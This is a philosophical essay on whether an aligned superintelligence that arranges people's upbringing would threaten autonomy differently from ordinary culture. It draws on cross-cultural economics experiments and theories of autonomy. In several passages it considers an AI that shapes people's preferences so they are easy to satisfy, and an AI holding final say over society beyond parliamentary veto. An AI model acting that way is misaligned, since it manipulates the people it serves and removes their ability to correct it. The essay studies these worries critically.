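# Would an aligned superintelligence differ in kind from the human cultures that already condition their members?

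## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind?

An aligned superintelligence is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any human or human institution, that reliably aims at what is good for people. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people could live under such a system and still run their own lives. Part of the disagreement is about whether its influence would differ in kind from that of a culture. Nobody chooses the culture in which they learn to speak, to want things and to judge, yet few people think this makes them unfree. If a well-meaning AI took over the teaching, it might change nothing important, or it might put people under a new kind of power.

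### Terms

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community can do things that no single person could, but Bostrom thought them too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and he remarked that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A culture is even more loosely integrated, so it would not qualify either.

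"Aligned" is harder to define. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold want machines whose goals reliably match our own values, but also say the machines should be ethically superhuman, since people do rather poorly by their own standards. These demands can conflict. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes one formulation in which alignment means reducing the gap between people's true preferences and the AI's model of them. But preferences change, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that an AI that optimises for what a person currently wants may shift or manipulate those wants. Defining alignment by what is good for people avoids tying it to changing preferences, and leaves open how far a good life consists in getting what one wants.

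An aligned superintelligence might do no more than give advice. A *steward* is one that has the final say over the conditions in which people live and grow up. If it proposes a school curriculum and a parliament can throw the proposal out, it is an adviser. If its curriculum stands however the parliament votes, it is a steward, and it remains one even if it usually leaves the schools alone. (A steward could come about through a handover, the deliberate transfer of the final say over society to AI, which Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, attacks and which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also opposes.)

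*Culture* means the beliefs, norms, skills and institutions that people in a group acquire from one another and pass on, such as a language, a way of baking bread, the rule that guests eat first, or a system of courts. *Conditioning* is any process, planned or not, by which a social environment shapes what people want, believe and are able to choose. This is much broader than the conditioned reflexes of Pavlov's dogs. A child who picks up her parents' accent has been conditioned, and so has a smoker who comes to dislike cigarettes after a public health campaign.

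A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee or a life of teaching above a life of trade. *Agency* is the capacity to form aims and act on them effectively. A prisoner who dreams of opening a bakery has an aim, but he has little agency to pursue it while he is locked up. *Autonomy* is governing one's life by values that are in some sense one's own, and theories disagree about what makes them so. A person can have considerable agency while it is doubtful that she has autonomy. For example, a recruit to a cult may be very successful at raising money for it, while her friends doubt that the aims are really hers. A steward might therefore enlarge what people can do and still leave open whose values they are acting on.

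### The comparison argument

The case for thinking that a steward would bring nothing new has four steps:

1. Culture forms our preferences and our capacity to choose.
2. We do not think that this alone makes us unfree, or makes our culture illegitimate.
3. A benevolent steward would do the same thing with better aims.
4. So a steward would differ from a culture only in degree.

Premise 1 is the least disputed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could gradually erode human influence, notes as a complication that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. Its example is the modern Western idea that individuality and freedom are central to a good life, which many earlier cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's related claim that scarcity early in life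 favours conformity and security, while stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression. If Inglehart is right, even the desire for autonomy depends partly on circumstances that nobody chose.

The word "alone" in premise 2 matters because people do criticise cultures for the preferences they produce. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who study how unequal power shapes what people want about work, care and obedience, and who refuse to take those wants at face value. Their objection is to the inequality, and no one raises it about a girl who learned Finnish from her mother.

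The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which claims that the steward's aims would be better and that the activity would be the same. The first claim follows from the definition of a steward. The second is open to doubt, because an AI that both forms people's wants and satisfies them has a shortcut that an ordinary servant lacks: it can make people easy to please. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that when preferences depend on the system's own operation, satisfying them amounts to shaping people rather than serving them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from the flourishing that goes with a commitment a person has reflected on, endorses and can still revise. A steward that aimed at people's good would presumably avoid the crude shortcut. It would still have to decide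 which wants to encourage, whereas a culture makes no decisions because it is not a single agent.

Better alignment does not reduce the problem, either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests that the more strongly a system is aligned, the more people will trust it, and the more it will therefore shape its users' values.

### Two readings of the argument

The argument has two readings, and it is easy to slide between them.

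On the *sceptical reading*, nobody is autonomous to begin with, because everyone's values come from outside. A steward would therefore take away nothing that people now have. Two recent pieces come close to this view. *Humans Were Never in Control* (Hanania, 2026) disputes an essay in which the journalist Kelsey Piper imagines a rich but dispiriting AI future, and its title implies that there was no control to lose. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) responds to the columnist Ezra Klein, who had asked whether readers would accept great wealth if it meant barely understanding the world they lived in. Fondacaro replies that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do, and he calls it a fallacy to analyse individuals while treating the context that shapes them as fixed background. But control and understanding are not the same as autonomy. A woman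 can govern her life by her own values in a society that nobody steers and that she only half understands.

On the *permissive reading*, people formed by a culture are autonomous. Their upbringing may even have made them so, since a child with no upbringing could hardly choose anything. People formed by a steward can then be autonomous too.

Both readings are reassuring, but their premises conflict. The sceptical reading depends on the premise that values from an unchosen source can never be a person's own. This contradicts the claim in premise 2 that conditioning alone does not make us unfree. It also implies that a regime that drilled its children in obedience from the cradle would take no autonomy from them, because they would have none to lose. Anyone who thinks the regime does take some has a reason to reject the premise. Even a convinced sceptic would also need to assume that autonomy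 is the only thing at stake, because people without autonomy could still lose agency or a say in how their society runs.

The permissive reading keeps premise 2 but requires a premise of parity, that whatever makes culturally formed people autonomous is also present in people whom a steward has formed. Parity looks easy to establish if autonomy depends only on how a person now relates to her values. But if autonomy depends on how she acquired them, or on who now has power over her, parity is the point in dispute.

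A defender of the comparison argument can present the two readings as a dilemma. If culturally formed people are not autonomous, a steward removes no autonomy, and if they are autonomous, it still removes none. The dilemma is valid once both extra premises are added. But doubts about whether anyone is autonomous do not support the claim of parity, which needs a separate argument.

### The gap, and how to test for a difference in kind

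The conclusion does not follow from premise 2, because some conditioning can be unavoidable without every source of it being equally acceptable. Every child has to be raised by somebody, but that doesn't make a kind kidnapper as good as the child's parents. People who accept that conditioning is everywhere still distinguish between kinds of it. *Constructive Alignment* holds that any design influences what people come to want, because it widens the scope for some actions and narrows it for others. Yet it also reports that bioethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those that arise under coercion or pathology. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly says that even if culture largely determines human preferences, one can still ask how well different cultural patterns serve the people who live in them.

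The comparison argument could still be right, but it needs support for the claim that the steward and the culture are alike in every respect that matters. Critics need to show that a particular difference matters, since a steward would differ from a culture in many ways and most of them are irrelevant.

A *difference in kind* is a difference in some morally relevant feature that changes the verdict and is not just more or less of the same thing. We can test for one by taking a feature that only the steward or only the culture has, imagining two cases that differ only in that feature, and asking whether the verdict changes. Consent passes this test in medicine. If two surgeons make the same incision with the same skill and good result, but only one of the patients agreed to it, the other has been assaulted. The material a steward is made of seems to fail the test. Bostrom's definition allows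 a superintelligence to run on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue, and it is hard to see why people would be freer under one than the other.

The test has several difficulties. A feature may matter only in combination with others. Perfect foresight might be a threat in a ruler, but not in a hermit with no influence. The test must also specify which question is being answered, because "Is this person less autonomous?" and "Did anyone have the right to do this to her?" can have different answers. A difference may count in the steward's favour, since a steward might care about the people it conditions and no culture as such does. And a difference in degree can be reason enough to refuse something, as ten times the normal dose of a medicine can kill. So even if step 4 is true, it does not by itself show that a steward would be acceptable.

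The main candidates for a difference in kind are planning, intention, foresight, unchecked power, and the loss of people's hold on what shapes them.

### Ana and Bea

Ana wants to stay in the valley where she was born and teach at its school. Her parents liked the place, a good teacher came to the school when she was nine, and an aunt who had left came back unhappy. Nobody planned any of this with Ana's future in mind.

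Bea wants the same life as Ana, in a valley exactly like Ana's. A steward arranged Bea's upbringing. It chose which teacher would come and in what year, and it foresaw that Bea would grow up wanting to teach in the valley. It also knew of other arrangements under which she would have wanted to go to sea. It correctly judged that this life would be good for her.

The two women are psychologically identical. They share every belief, preference and ability, and would respond in the same way to a new argument or a job offer from the coast. Neither has ever wondered who, if anyone, arranged her childhood. If Bea knew about the steward, she would have a belief that Ana lacks, and if the steward had lied to her, the lie might explain any unease about her case. The steward also used only ordinary means, such as teachers, books and company. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop fine-grained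 control of human mood and motivation, but a steward that rewired Bea directly would raise a separate objection.

In this story, alignment has succeeded, so the steward has no hidden goals and has not misunderstood what is good for people. Price and Vold divide worries about powerful AI into a "getting started" problem, how to give machines the right goals, and a "destination" problem, whether people would sacrifice their autonomy to the machines even if the goals were right. They imagine guides so skilful that people never notice the fences, and ask whether anyone wants life in "a well-curated moral zoo". Bea's case is entirely a destination problem. Successful alignment does not solve that problem by definition, because a steward may care about Bea's autonomy and still hold a position that diminishes it, just as a king who sincerely loves liberty still has power over his subjects.

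If Bea is less free than Ana, the reason must be how her values came about or her present relation to the steward, rather than anything she thinks or feels. Comparing the two does not show which, because Bea's upbringing was at once planned, intended and foreseen by something with the final say over her valley. Separating these features requires variants of the story that each change only one. It is also hard to tell from two individuals whether people have lost control over what shapes them. That depends on whether the people of either valley could change what its school teaches.

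The story also assumes that the culture of an ordinary valley can explain a wish like Ana's. If cultures only slightly changed preferences that people would have had anyway, a steward that decided Bea's preferences in advance would be doing something no culture does, and premise 1 would be false as stated.

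## How strongly do cultures shape what their members want?

Premise 1 of the comparison argument is that culture forms our preferences. This is hard to test because societies differ in income, law, climate and genes as well as in what their members learn from one another. If Danes want longer holidays than Americans, the reason might be Danish culture or just Danish taxes. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of culture by giving people in different societies the same task, comparing people of different ancestry who live in the same country, and studying what happens after a government changes the institutions people grow up with.

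### The same game in fifteen societies

The ultimatum game has two players, who don't know each other's identity. The proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share, and if she refuses, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive offer, and the proposer, expecting this, should offer as little as possible. University students instead offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

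Since nearly all the early players were students, nobody knew whether these habits were human nature or particular to students. In *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. In total, 564 pairs each played once for at least a day's local wages. Mean offers ranged from about 25 per cent among the Quichua of the Amazon to 57 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Responders varied as well. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were 30 per cent or less, while the Hadza of Tanzania refused about a quarter of theirs. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half.

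The researchers' procedures varied from site to site. This is a weakness, but it probably does not explain the spread in offers. Henrich ran the same procedure himself with three groups, and mean offers still differed: 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru, 34 per cent among Mapuche farmers and 48 per cent among students in Los Angeles.

Henrich and colleagues found that group membership accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers (a measure of how widely offers spread around the average). Once they allowed for group membership, a proposer's age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not predict the offer. Averages for whole groups were more predictable. Two features of a society, how far its economy depends on cooperation beyond the family and how far it is integrated into markets, accounted for 47 per cent of the variance between group averages. So one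 can predict fairly well that the Shona of Zimbabwe will offer more on average than the Hadza, but still have little idea what a particular Hadza man will offer.

It is not known whether trading with strangers makes people fair-minded or fair-minded people find it easier to trade. Some samples were also tiny, such as the ten pairs of Kazakhs. And an offer reflects expectations as well as wants, since a generous proposer may like fairness or just fear refusal. In a variant called the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse, which removes that fear. Only three of the societies played it, but their members still gave away between 20 and 32 per cent on average, and hardly anyone gave nothing, the most common choice among students.

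### Different ancestry, same country

The societies in these experiments differed in their economies as well as their norms. To separate the two, Fogli and Fernandez (2009), in *Culture*, studied second-generation American women, whose families had come from many countries but who all faced American laws and employers. They used past rates of female employment and fertility in each woman's country of ancestry as a stand-in for her inherited culture. Both rates helped predict how much the women worked and how many children they had. Childcare laws in Portugal cannot directly affect a woman in Ohio, so the obvious explanation is that her family passed on beliefs and preferences about what women do.

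Other explanations are possible. A national employment rate is a crude measure of what happened in a particular home, and daughters can inherit money, neighbours and contacts along with beliefs. Emigrants may also be untypical of the country they leave.

Griaznova (2025), in *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, shows how much this last problem can matter. She followed immigrants in West Germany between 1997 and 2002 and compared their views on the welfare state with those of native Germans. Immigrants from Poland soon held much the same views as West Germans, but partly because people who move abroad for work already tend to want less redistribution. Immigrants from Russia and Kazakhstan were mostly ethnic Germans whom the German state had helped to resettle, so they were less self-selected. They adapted more slowly, and only on some questions. With 147 people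 from Russia and 140 from Kazakhstan, the estimates are rough, but they suggest that a new society changes what adults want without fully replacing the preferences they arrived with.

### East and West Germany

A state can also set out to change people's views. For about four decades East Germans lived under a communist government with heavy state intervention, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treated Germany's division and reunification as an experiment. They used the 1997 and 2002 waves of a large household survey, which asked whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people in need of care.

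Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did, even after controlling for economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older people, who had spent longer under communism. The gap was closing, and the researchers calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) added a survey wave from 2017 and found that the convergence had slowed sharply. In 1997 easterners were between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points more likely than comparable westerners to hold the state mainly or wholly responsible. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 3.6 to 6.5 points. At the pace of the following 15 years, the gap over the unemployed would close by 2025, but the gap over the sick would take 98 years from 2017 to close, and the gap over people needing care would take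 208. A linear extrapolation across two centuries is not a reliable forecast, but it shows how much the first estimate depended on a five-year trend.

The same study looked at 867 people born between 1990 and 1999, who had never lived in a divided Germany. Those with a parent from the East leaned more towards the state on all five questions, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in an eastern region made no significant difference. This suggests that young people got these views more from their parents than from their surroundings.

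Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, object that East and West Germany already differed before the war. The Allies drew the border between them along old provincial boundaries. In 1925 the working-class share of the labour force was 35.6 per cent in the western counties and nearly 12 percentage points higher in the eastern ones. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 25.4 per cent of the vote in the future West and 40.6 per cent in the future East, and the Communists did almost twice as well in the East. Protestants there also took communion less often. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Later surveys found that these migrants wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did, so their departure would have widened the gap between East and West even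 if communism had changed nobody's views.

Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that the gap is largest among people who lived longest under the two systems, and that individuals converged once they shared a system. These patterns would be an odd coincidence if the regimes had nothing to do with the gap, but neither is decisive.

An old regional difference that was fading anyway would also be largest among the oldest people. The convergence of individuals is better evidence, because neither pre-war votes nor early emigration can explain why the same easterners and westerners differed less in 2002 than in 1997. Griaznova asks whether the two sides moved towards each other. On security for the sick, the estimates for people who answered all three waves imply that westerners' views changed more than easterners' did, so the convergence was not simply a matter of easterners shedding communist views.

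Living under communism therefore probably made East Germans more favourable to the state, though by less than the raw gap. The effect also varies by issue. According to *The East–West Gap in Pay Fairness Perceptions Converged Between 2009 and 2023*, easterners and westerners came to differ less over whether their pay was fair, even though hourly wages in the East were still about 17 per cent lower in 2023.

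### China's new textbooks

The German comparison cannot isolate which influences shaped people's preferences. East Germans had different schools, jobs, newspapers and pensions, and NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions the teaching of communism's virtues in schools as just one possible cause. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) could study the effect of schoolbooks almost separately from other influences.

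Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced a new high school politics curriculum, with the stated aim of giving students a "correct worldview". Provinces adopted it in different years, and only for students just entering high school, so two students from the same province who started a year apart could have used entirely different textbooks. Researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who started high school just before the change in their province with those who started just after. To remove any general trend among the young, they subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces where the textbooks had not changed.

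Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. All of this was what the government wanted. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books had not just made them more trusting. The typical shift was 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, which would move someone from the middle of the range to somewhere around the 56th percentile. The study also reports persuasion rates, the share of people not already holding a view whom the curriculum brought round to it. The median was 8 per cent, and more than a quarter of the items had rates above 20 per cent. (Experimenters now measure the persuasiveness of AI systems too, which bears on what a steward could foresee.)

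The curriculum did not have all the effects the government wanted. It did not significantly change students' sense of national identity, and their views on protecting the environment moved, if anything, away from the government's aim. Students who had used the new books made fewer risky investments, but their political activity hardly differed from that of students who had not.

Peking University students are an academic elite who had to master these books to get in, so other teenagers may have absorbed less from them. Provinces did not adopt the curriculum at random, although the results held up when the researchers allowed each province its own trend. Some respondents may also have given the answers they thought were expected. The environmental result counts against this, since students trying to please the authorities would presumably have given the expected answers there too.

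The Chinese case is useful for the comparison argument because the conditioning was deliberate and the state wrote down its aims. Even with control of the textbooks and the exams, a powerful state shifted opinion only modestly on some subjects and failed to shift it on others. That is far less than could be done by a steward that can foresee what Bea in particular will want.

### What cultures leave undetermined

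People from the same country differ more in their values than they would if culture fixed those values. Fischer and Schwartz, in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), used large surveys from dozens of countries that asked people how important they considered values such as tradition, achievement, security and independence. Most of the variance was between individuals in the same country, and differences between countries typically accounted for about a tenth of it or less. Conformity was among the values that varied most by country. The surveys rely on people's ratings of themselves, and people may judge how traditional they are by comparing themselves with their neighbours, which would hide some of the differences between countries.

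Culture may account for more than a tenth of what we value, because variance between countries reflects only the ways in which countries differ. Almost every adult speaks a language, so countries don't differ in whether people speak one, yet no child learns to speak without other people. Similarly, if every culture teaches its children to keep promises and care for their relatives, the figures won't show the effect of that teaching. Evolution may also have contributed to these shared values, and comparisons between countries can't separate its effect from that of culture. A country can also contain several cultures. A Bavarian farming village and a student district in Berlin may pass on different values, and the surveys count the result as variation within Germany.

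Twin studies divide the variation differently. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in one home. Suppose that identical twins' scores on some attitude correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.4. In the simplest model, the share of variance due to genes is twice the difference between these correlations, 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. Subtracting this genetic share from the identical twins' correlation of 0.6 leaves 0.2 for the home and whatever else the twins share. The remaining 0.4 of the variance comes from separate experiences, chance and measurement error.

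Alford, Funk and Hibbing applied this method to American twins in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). They attributed roughly two-fifths of the variation in an overall index of conservatism to genes and about a fifth to a common upbringing. For party identification, though, upbringing counted for much more than genes did.

Twin studies assume that parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their attitudes. Critics doubt this, and if they are right, the estimated genetic share is too high. Like surveys of values, twin studies also miss what a culture gives to everybody, because the twins in a study usually grow up in one country and shared influences add nothing to the differences between them. A genetic share of two-fifths in the United States does not mean that an American twin raised in Saudi Arabia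 would have had similar politics. It does give reason to doubt that East German children resemble their parents only because of teaching, since parents also pass on genes.

People can also reject what their culture teaches. The psychologist Elliot Turiel has long argued that children distinguish rules about harm and fairness from conventions, such as what to wear to school, from an early age, rather than simply absorbing norms. For *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts* (1994), Cecilia Wainryb and Turiel interviewed members of a Druze community in Israel, where husbands and fathers had authority over women's choices about work, study and friends. Many of the women judged these restrictions unfair, but they often thought a wife should still obey because her husband could make her suffer if she didn't.

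Interviews about invented situations in one community show that outward behaviour can be misleading, although they cannot show how common such dissent is. An observer who saw only the women's obedience might conclude that they had come to want what their culture prescribed. Some people who disagree with their community's norms leave, but others stay and keep their opinions to themselves.

A defender of premise 1 can answer that the women's idea of fairness also came from their culture, and may well be right. A tradition can teach both that wives should obey and that everyone should be just, and a woman can use one teaching to object to the other. Her culture would still have conditioned her in the broad sense, since it supplied both the rule and the grounds for objecting to it, but it wouldn't have settled which she will side with.

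### How minorities keep their traits

Many small religious and linguistic groups have lasted for centuries, although one would expect them to dissolve into the majority if children copied whoever they happened to meet. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier explain their survival with a simple model in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001).

Everyone in the model has one of two traits, *a* or *b*, such as belonging to a minority religion or to the majority one. Each parent has one child. The symbols are:

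- q is the share of the parents' generation with trait *a*, and q' is the share in the children's generation.
- d_a is the probability that a parent with trait *a* succeeds in passing it on directly.
- d_b is the same probability for a parent with trait *b*.

A child whose parent does not succeed copies a random member of the parents' generation, and so picks up *a* with probability q. A child of an *a*-parent can get trait *a* from the parent or, failing that, from someone else, with a total probability of d_a + (1 − d_a)q. A child of a *b*-parent can get it only from someone else, with probability (1 − d_b)q. Weighting the two kinds of family by their numbers gives

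q' = q[d_a + (1 − d_a)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d_b)q.

Taking out the common factor q leaves

q' = q[d_a + q − q·d_a + 1 − q − d_b + q·d_b] = q[1 + (1 − q)(d_a − d_b)],

which is the same as

q' = q + q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b).

The minority therefore grows if its parents succeed more often than majority parents do, and shrinks if they succeed less often. Suppose that a fifth of the population has trait *a*, so q = 0.2, and that d_a = 0.6 and d_b = 0.3. Then

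q' = 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.2 + 0.048 = 0.248.

Of 100 families with one child each, 20 are *a*-families. Twelve of their children take *a* from a parent, and of the other eight, 1.6 on average pick it up elsewhere. In the 80 *b*-families, 56 children do not take after their parent, and a fifth of these, 11.2, pick up *a*. In total, an average of 24.8 children have *a*.

Bisin and Verdier's main idea is that the two probabilities change, because parents choose how hard to try to pass on their own trait. If the probabilities were fixed, the minority would keep growing until everyone had trait *a*. Parents want their children to be like them, but teaching a child takes time and money. A majority parent can make less effort, since the child will probably pick up the majority trait at school or in the street. A minority parent can't rely on this and has more reason to make an effort,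 for instance by choosing a religious school or moving near other families of the same faith.

Suppose d_a = 0.75(1 − q) and d_b = 1.5q, so that each group tries harder the rarer it is. Here 0.75 and 1.5 stand for how much each group cares about passing on its trait, relative to how hard that is. At q = 0.2 this gives the same 0.6 and 0.3 as before. In the next round q is 0.248, the probabilities are 0.564 and 0.372, and the minority grows more slowly, to about 0.284. When it reaches a third of the population, both probabilities are 0.5 and growth stops. If it rose above a third, majority parents would succeed more often and the minority would shrink back. Neither trait dies out, even though in this example the majority cares twice as much about passing on its own.

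The same reasoning may explain why planned conditioning can misfire. A state that controls the schools can change whom children copy outside the home, but parents who dislike the result may respond by working harder to pass on their own traits at home. Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence from Vasiliki Fouka that attempts to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century backfired. The model doesn't account for people like the Druze women, though. Its children take a trait from somebody and keep it, without thinking it over or coming up with something new.

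### What remains of the first premise

Premise 1 holds in a weaker form. Where people grow up, who raises them and what the state puts in their schoolbooks all affect what they want, and some of these effects last for decades. But the influence is partial, because genes and individual experience matter too. It is also uneven. Chinese textbooks, for example, changed students' trust in officials but had little effect on their sense of national identity. And some people resist it, including parents who pass on something other than what the majority teaches and people who come to think their own culture's rules are unjust.

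The weaker premise is enough to support the claim that we did not choose our starting points, because nobody chooses their genes or their luck either. It gives less support to the claim that a steward would do the same thing as a culture. Ana's valley made her more likely to want to stay and teach, but a classmate with the same teacher and a similar aunt might have gone to sea. Bea's steward, by contrast, knew whether she would stay or leave.

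## If nobody chooses their first values, in what sense is anyone autonomous?

Neither Ana nor Bea chose the values she grew up with. If people must choose their first values to be autonomous, nobody is autonomous. Most philosophers who write about autonomy reject that requirement and look for some other relation between a person and her values that makes them hers. They disagree about what that relation is, and whether Ana and Bea differ in autonomy depends on which account one accepts.

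### The regress argument

The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody could pass the strict test. What he calls the Basic Argument is about responsibility for actions, but it is easy to adapt to autonomy. In outline:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on what you are like mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for what you are like, at least in some mental respects.
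3. To be truly responsible for that, you must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. But you can only make such a choice if you already have some principles to choose by, such as preferences, values or ideals. Call them P1.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, you must be truly responsible for having P1, so you must have chosen P1 as well.
6. To choose P1 you needed earlier principles, P2, and to choose those you needed P3, and so on.
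7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Suppose Ana decides at twenty to become more patient because she wants to be a good teacher. She wants that because she admired the teacher who came to the valley when she was nine. She never chose to be a child who would admire such a person.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, and Ana may well become more patient. But how she tries to change, and how well she succeeds, depend on what she was already like. And if a random event in her brain tipped the decision, she would be lucky or unlucky, but no more responsible. The argument therefore doesn't depend on determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens later.

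Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean a kind so strong that, if we had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that God could justly send some people to heaven and others to hell. To reach a conclusion about autonomy, we have to add the sceptical reading's premise that a value is a person's own only if she chose it. It then follows that nobody governs her life by values of her own.

Strawson accepts that this conclusion means no punishment or reward is ever ultimately just, and that punishing people for what they do is exactly as just as punishing them for the colour of their hair. In The Believer's *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, he says he can't really live with this from day to day, although he thinks philosophy can prove it with certainty.

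According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), all accounts of autonomy try to separate influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. A further problem with the adapted argument is that it removes this distinction, so a woman who changed her mind after reading a book would lack autonomy as much as a woman whose captors brainwashed her. A sceptic could still object to the brainwashing, but he would need a new word for what the reader has and the captive lacks. We could then ask whether Bea has as much of that as Ana does, and the sceptical reading would not have settled that question.

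The added premise is also doubtful. Strawson's main reply to his critics is that weaker notions of responsibility are not what people ordinarily believe in. That reply is less convincing for autonomy. When people say that someone runs her own life, they usually mean that she isn't bullied, hypnotised or addicted, and hardly ever that she created herself from nothing. Even for responsibility, Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand for self-creation.

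The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children help form themselves from birth, a little at first and then more. This process need not start with a first choice, just as learning to speak need not include a first moment at which the child can speak. He thought the demand that autonomous people choose their first values rests on a mistaken assumption that a self must be finished before it can shape itself.

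### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by looking at how a person's desires fit together now. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is about another desire, such as wanting the craving to go away or wanting it not to be what moves you. Frankfurt's example is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing his craving didn't move him to. He acts on his own desire, but in a clear sense he isn't in charge. A willing addict, who is happy to have the craving and to act on it, may be no more able to resist, yet on Frankfurt's view he governs himself.

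On this view, Ana's wish to teach is her own if she wholeheartedly stands behind it, even if she never chose it. Frankfurt said of someone in this position that "it really does not matter how he got that way".

Critics answer that the regress returns, because if a first-order desire needs the approval of a second-order one, the second-order desire might seem to need the approval of a third. Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment ends the series. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. Satisfaction stops the series because it is not a further desire that needs approval.

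A more serious problem is that a hypnotist might give someone a desire along with a wholehearted endorsement of it, and she would be satisfied. People can also be satisfied with deferring to others. Thomas Hill described a wife who moves house for her husband's career, buys the clothes he likes, rarely forms interests of her own, and counts those she does form as less important than his. She has no doubts about any of this, so she seems to pass Frankfurt's test.

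Gerald Dworkin's theory is similar but adds a condition to exclude the hypnotist. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. He also requires "procedural independence", which means that other people must not have influenced this reflection in ways that subvert the person's critical faculties. Education meets this condition if it improves those faculties.

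It is hard to tell which influences subvert people's reflection and which improve it without already knowing which people are autonomous. A school that teaches children to argue will also teach them whom to admire, and both lessons will affect how they later reflect.

### Looking at where a value came from

John Christman argues that whether a desire is authentic depends partly on how the person came to have it. In his early work, a desire is authentic if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. In the later version, she must not be alienated from the desire if she were to reflect on how she acquired it, meaning that she would neither reject it nor feel bad about it. Christman also requires that she be able to reflect competently.

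Christman's account handles many ordinary cases well. Imagine a man who has always wanted to be a surgeon and then learns that his father paid his friends to mock every other career. If the ambition now disgusts him, the account can explain why it was not fully his. If he is furious with his father but still loves surgery, he isn't alienated from the ambition, and it may be his own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports Paul Benson's objection to judging whether a person's values are autonomous by whether she would reject them if she knew how she had acquired them. He describes an 18-year-old student who does well and has many friends, yet feels worthless because she does not have the right look. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she would probably pass this test, and more thorough conditioning makes it easier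 to pass.

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, considers "psychological twins", two people with exactly the same mental structure. One developed it normally and the other acquired it through brainwashing. Weimer doubts that Christman's test can distinguish them, because a person's reaction to her history depends on the mind she has now.

The difficulty is a little different for Ana and Bea, because they have the same mind but would be reacting to different facts. Ana would reflect on an aunt who came home unhappy, and Bea on a steward that chose her teacher. The same mind could accept the first story and recoil from the second. Bea would then fail the test, and so would Ana if she had Bea's history. But to fail, Bea would have to recoil from her wish to teach, not just resent the steward.

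Alfred Mele thinks autonomy depends on a person's past itself rather than on how the person would react to it. His most famous example, retold in Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, involves two professors, Ann and Beth (not to be confused with Ana and Bea). Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves philosophy. Beth is just as talented, but over many years she has thought carefully about what matters to her and built a broader life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. He hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann productive, and then brainwashers who instill Ann's values in Beth and remove every competing value. Beth now stays in the office until evening and enjoys it. She is Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects, but it is hard to believe that she governs her life as Ann does.

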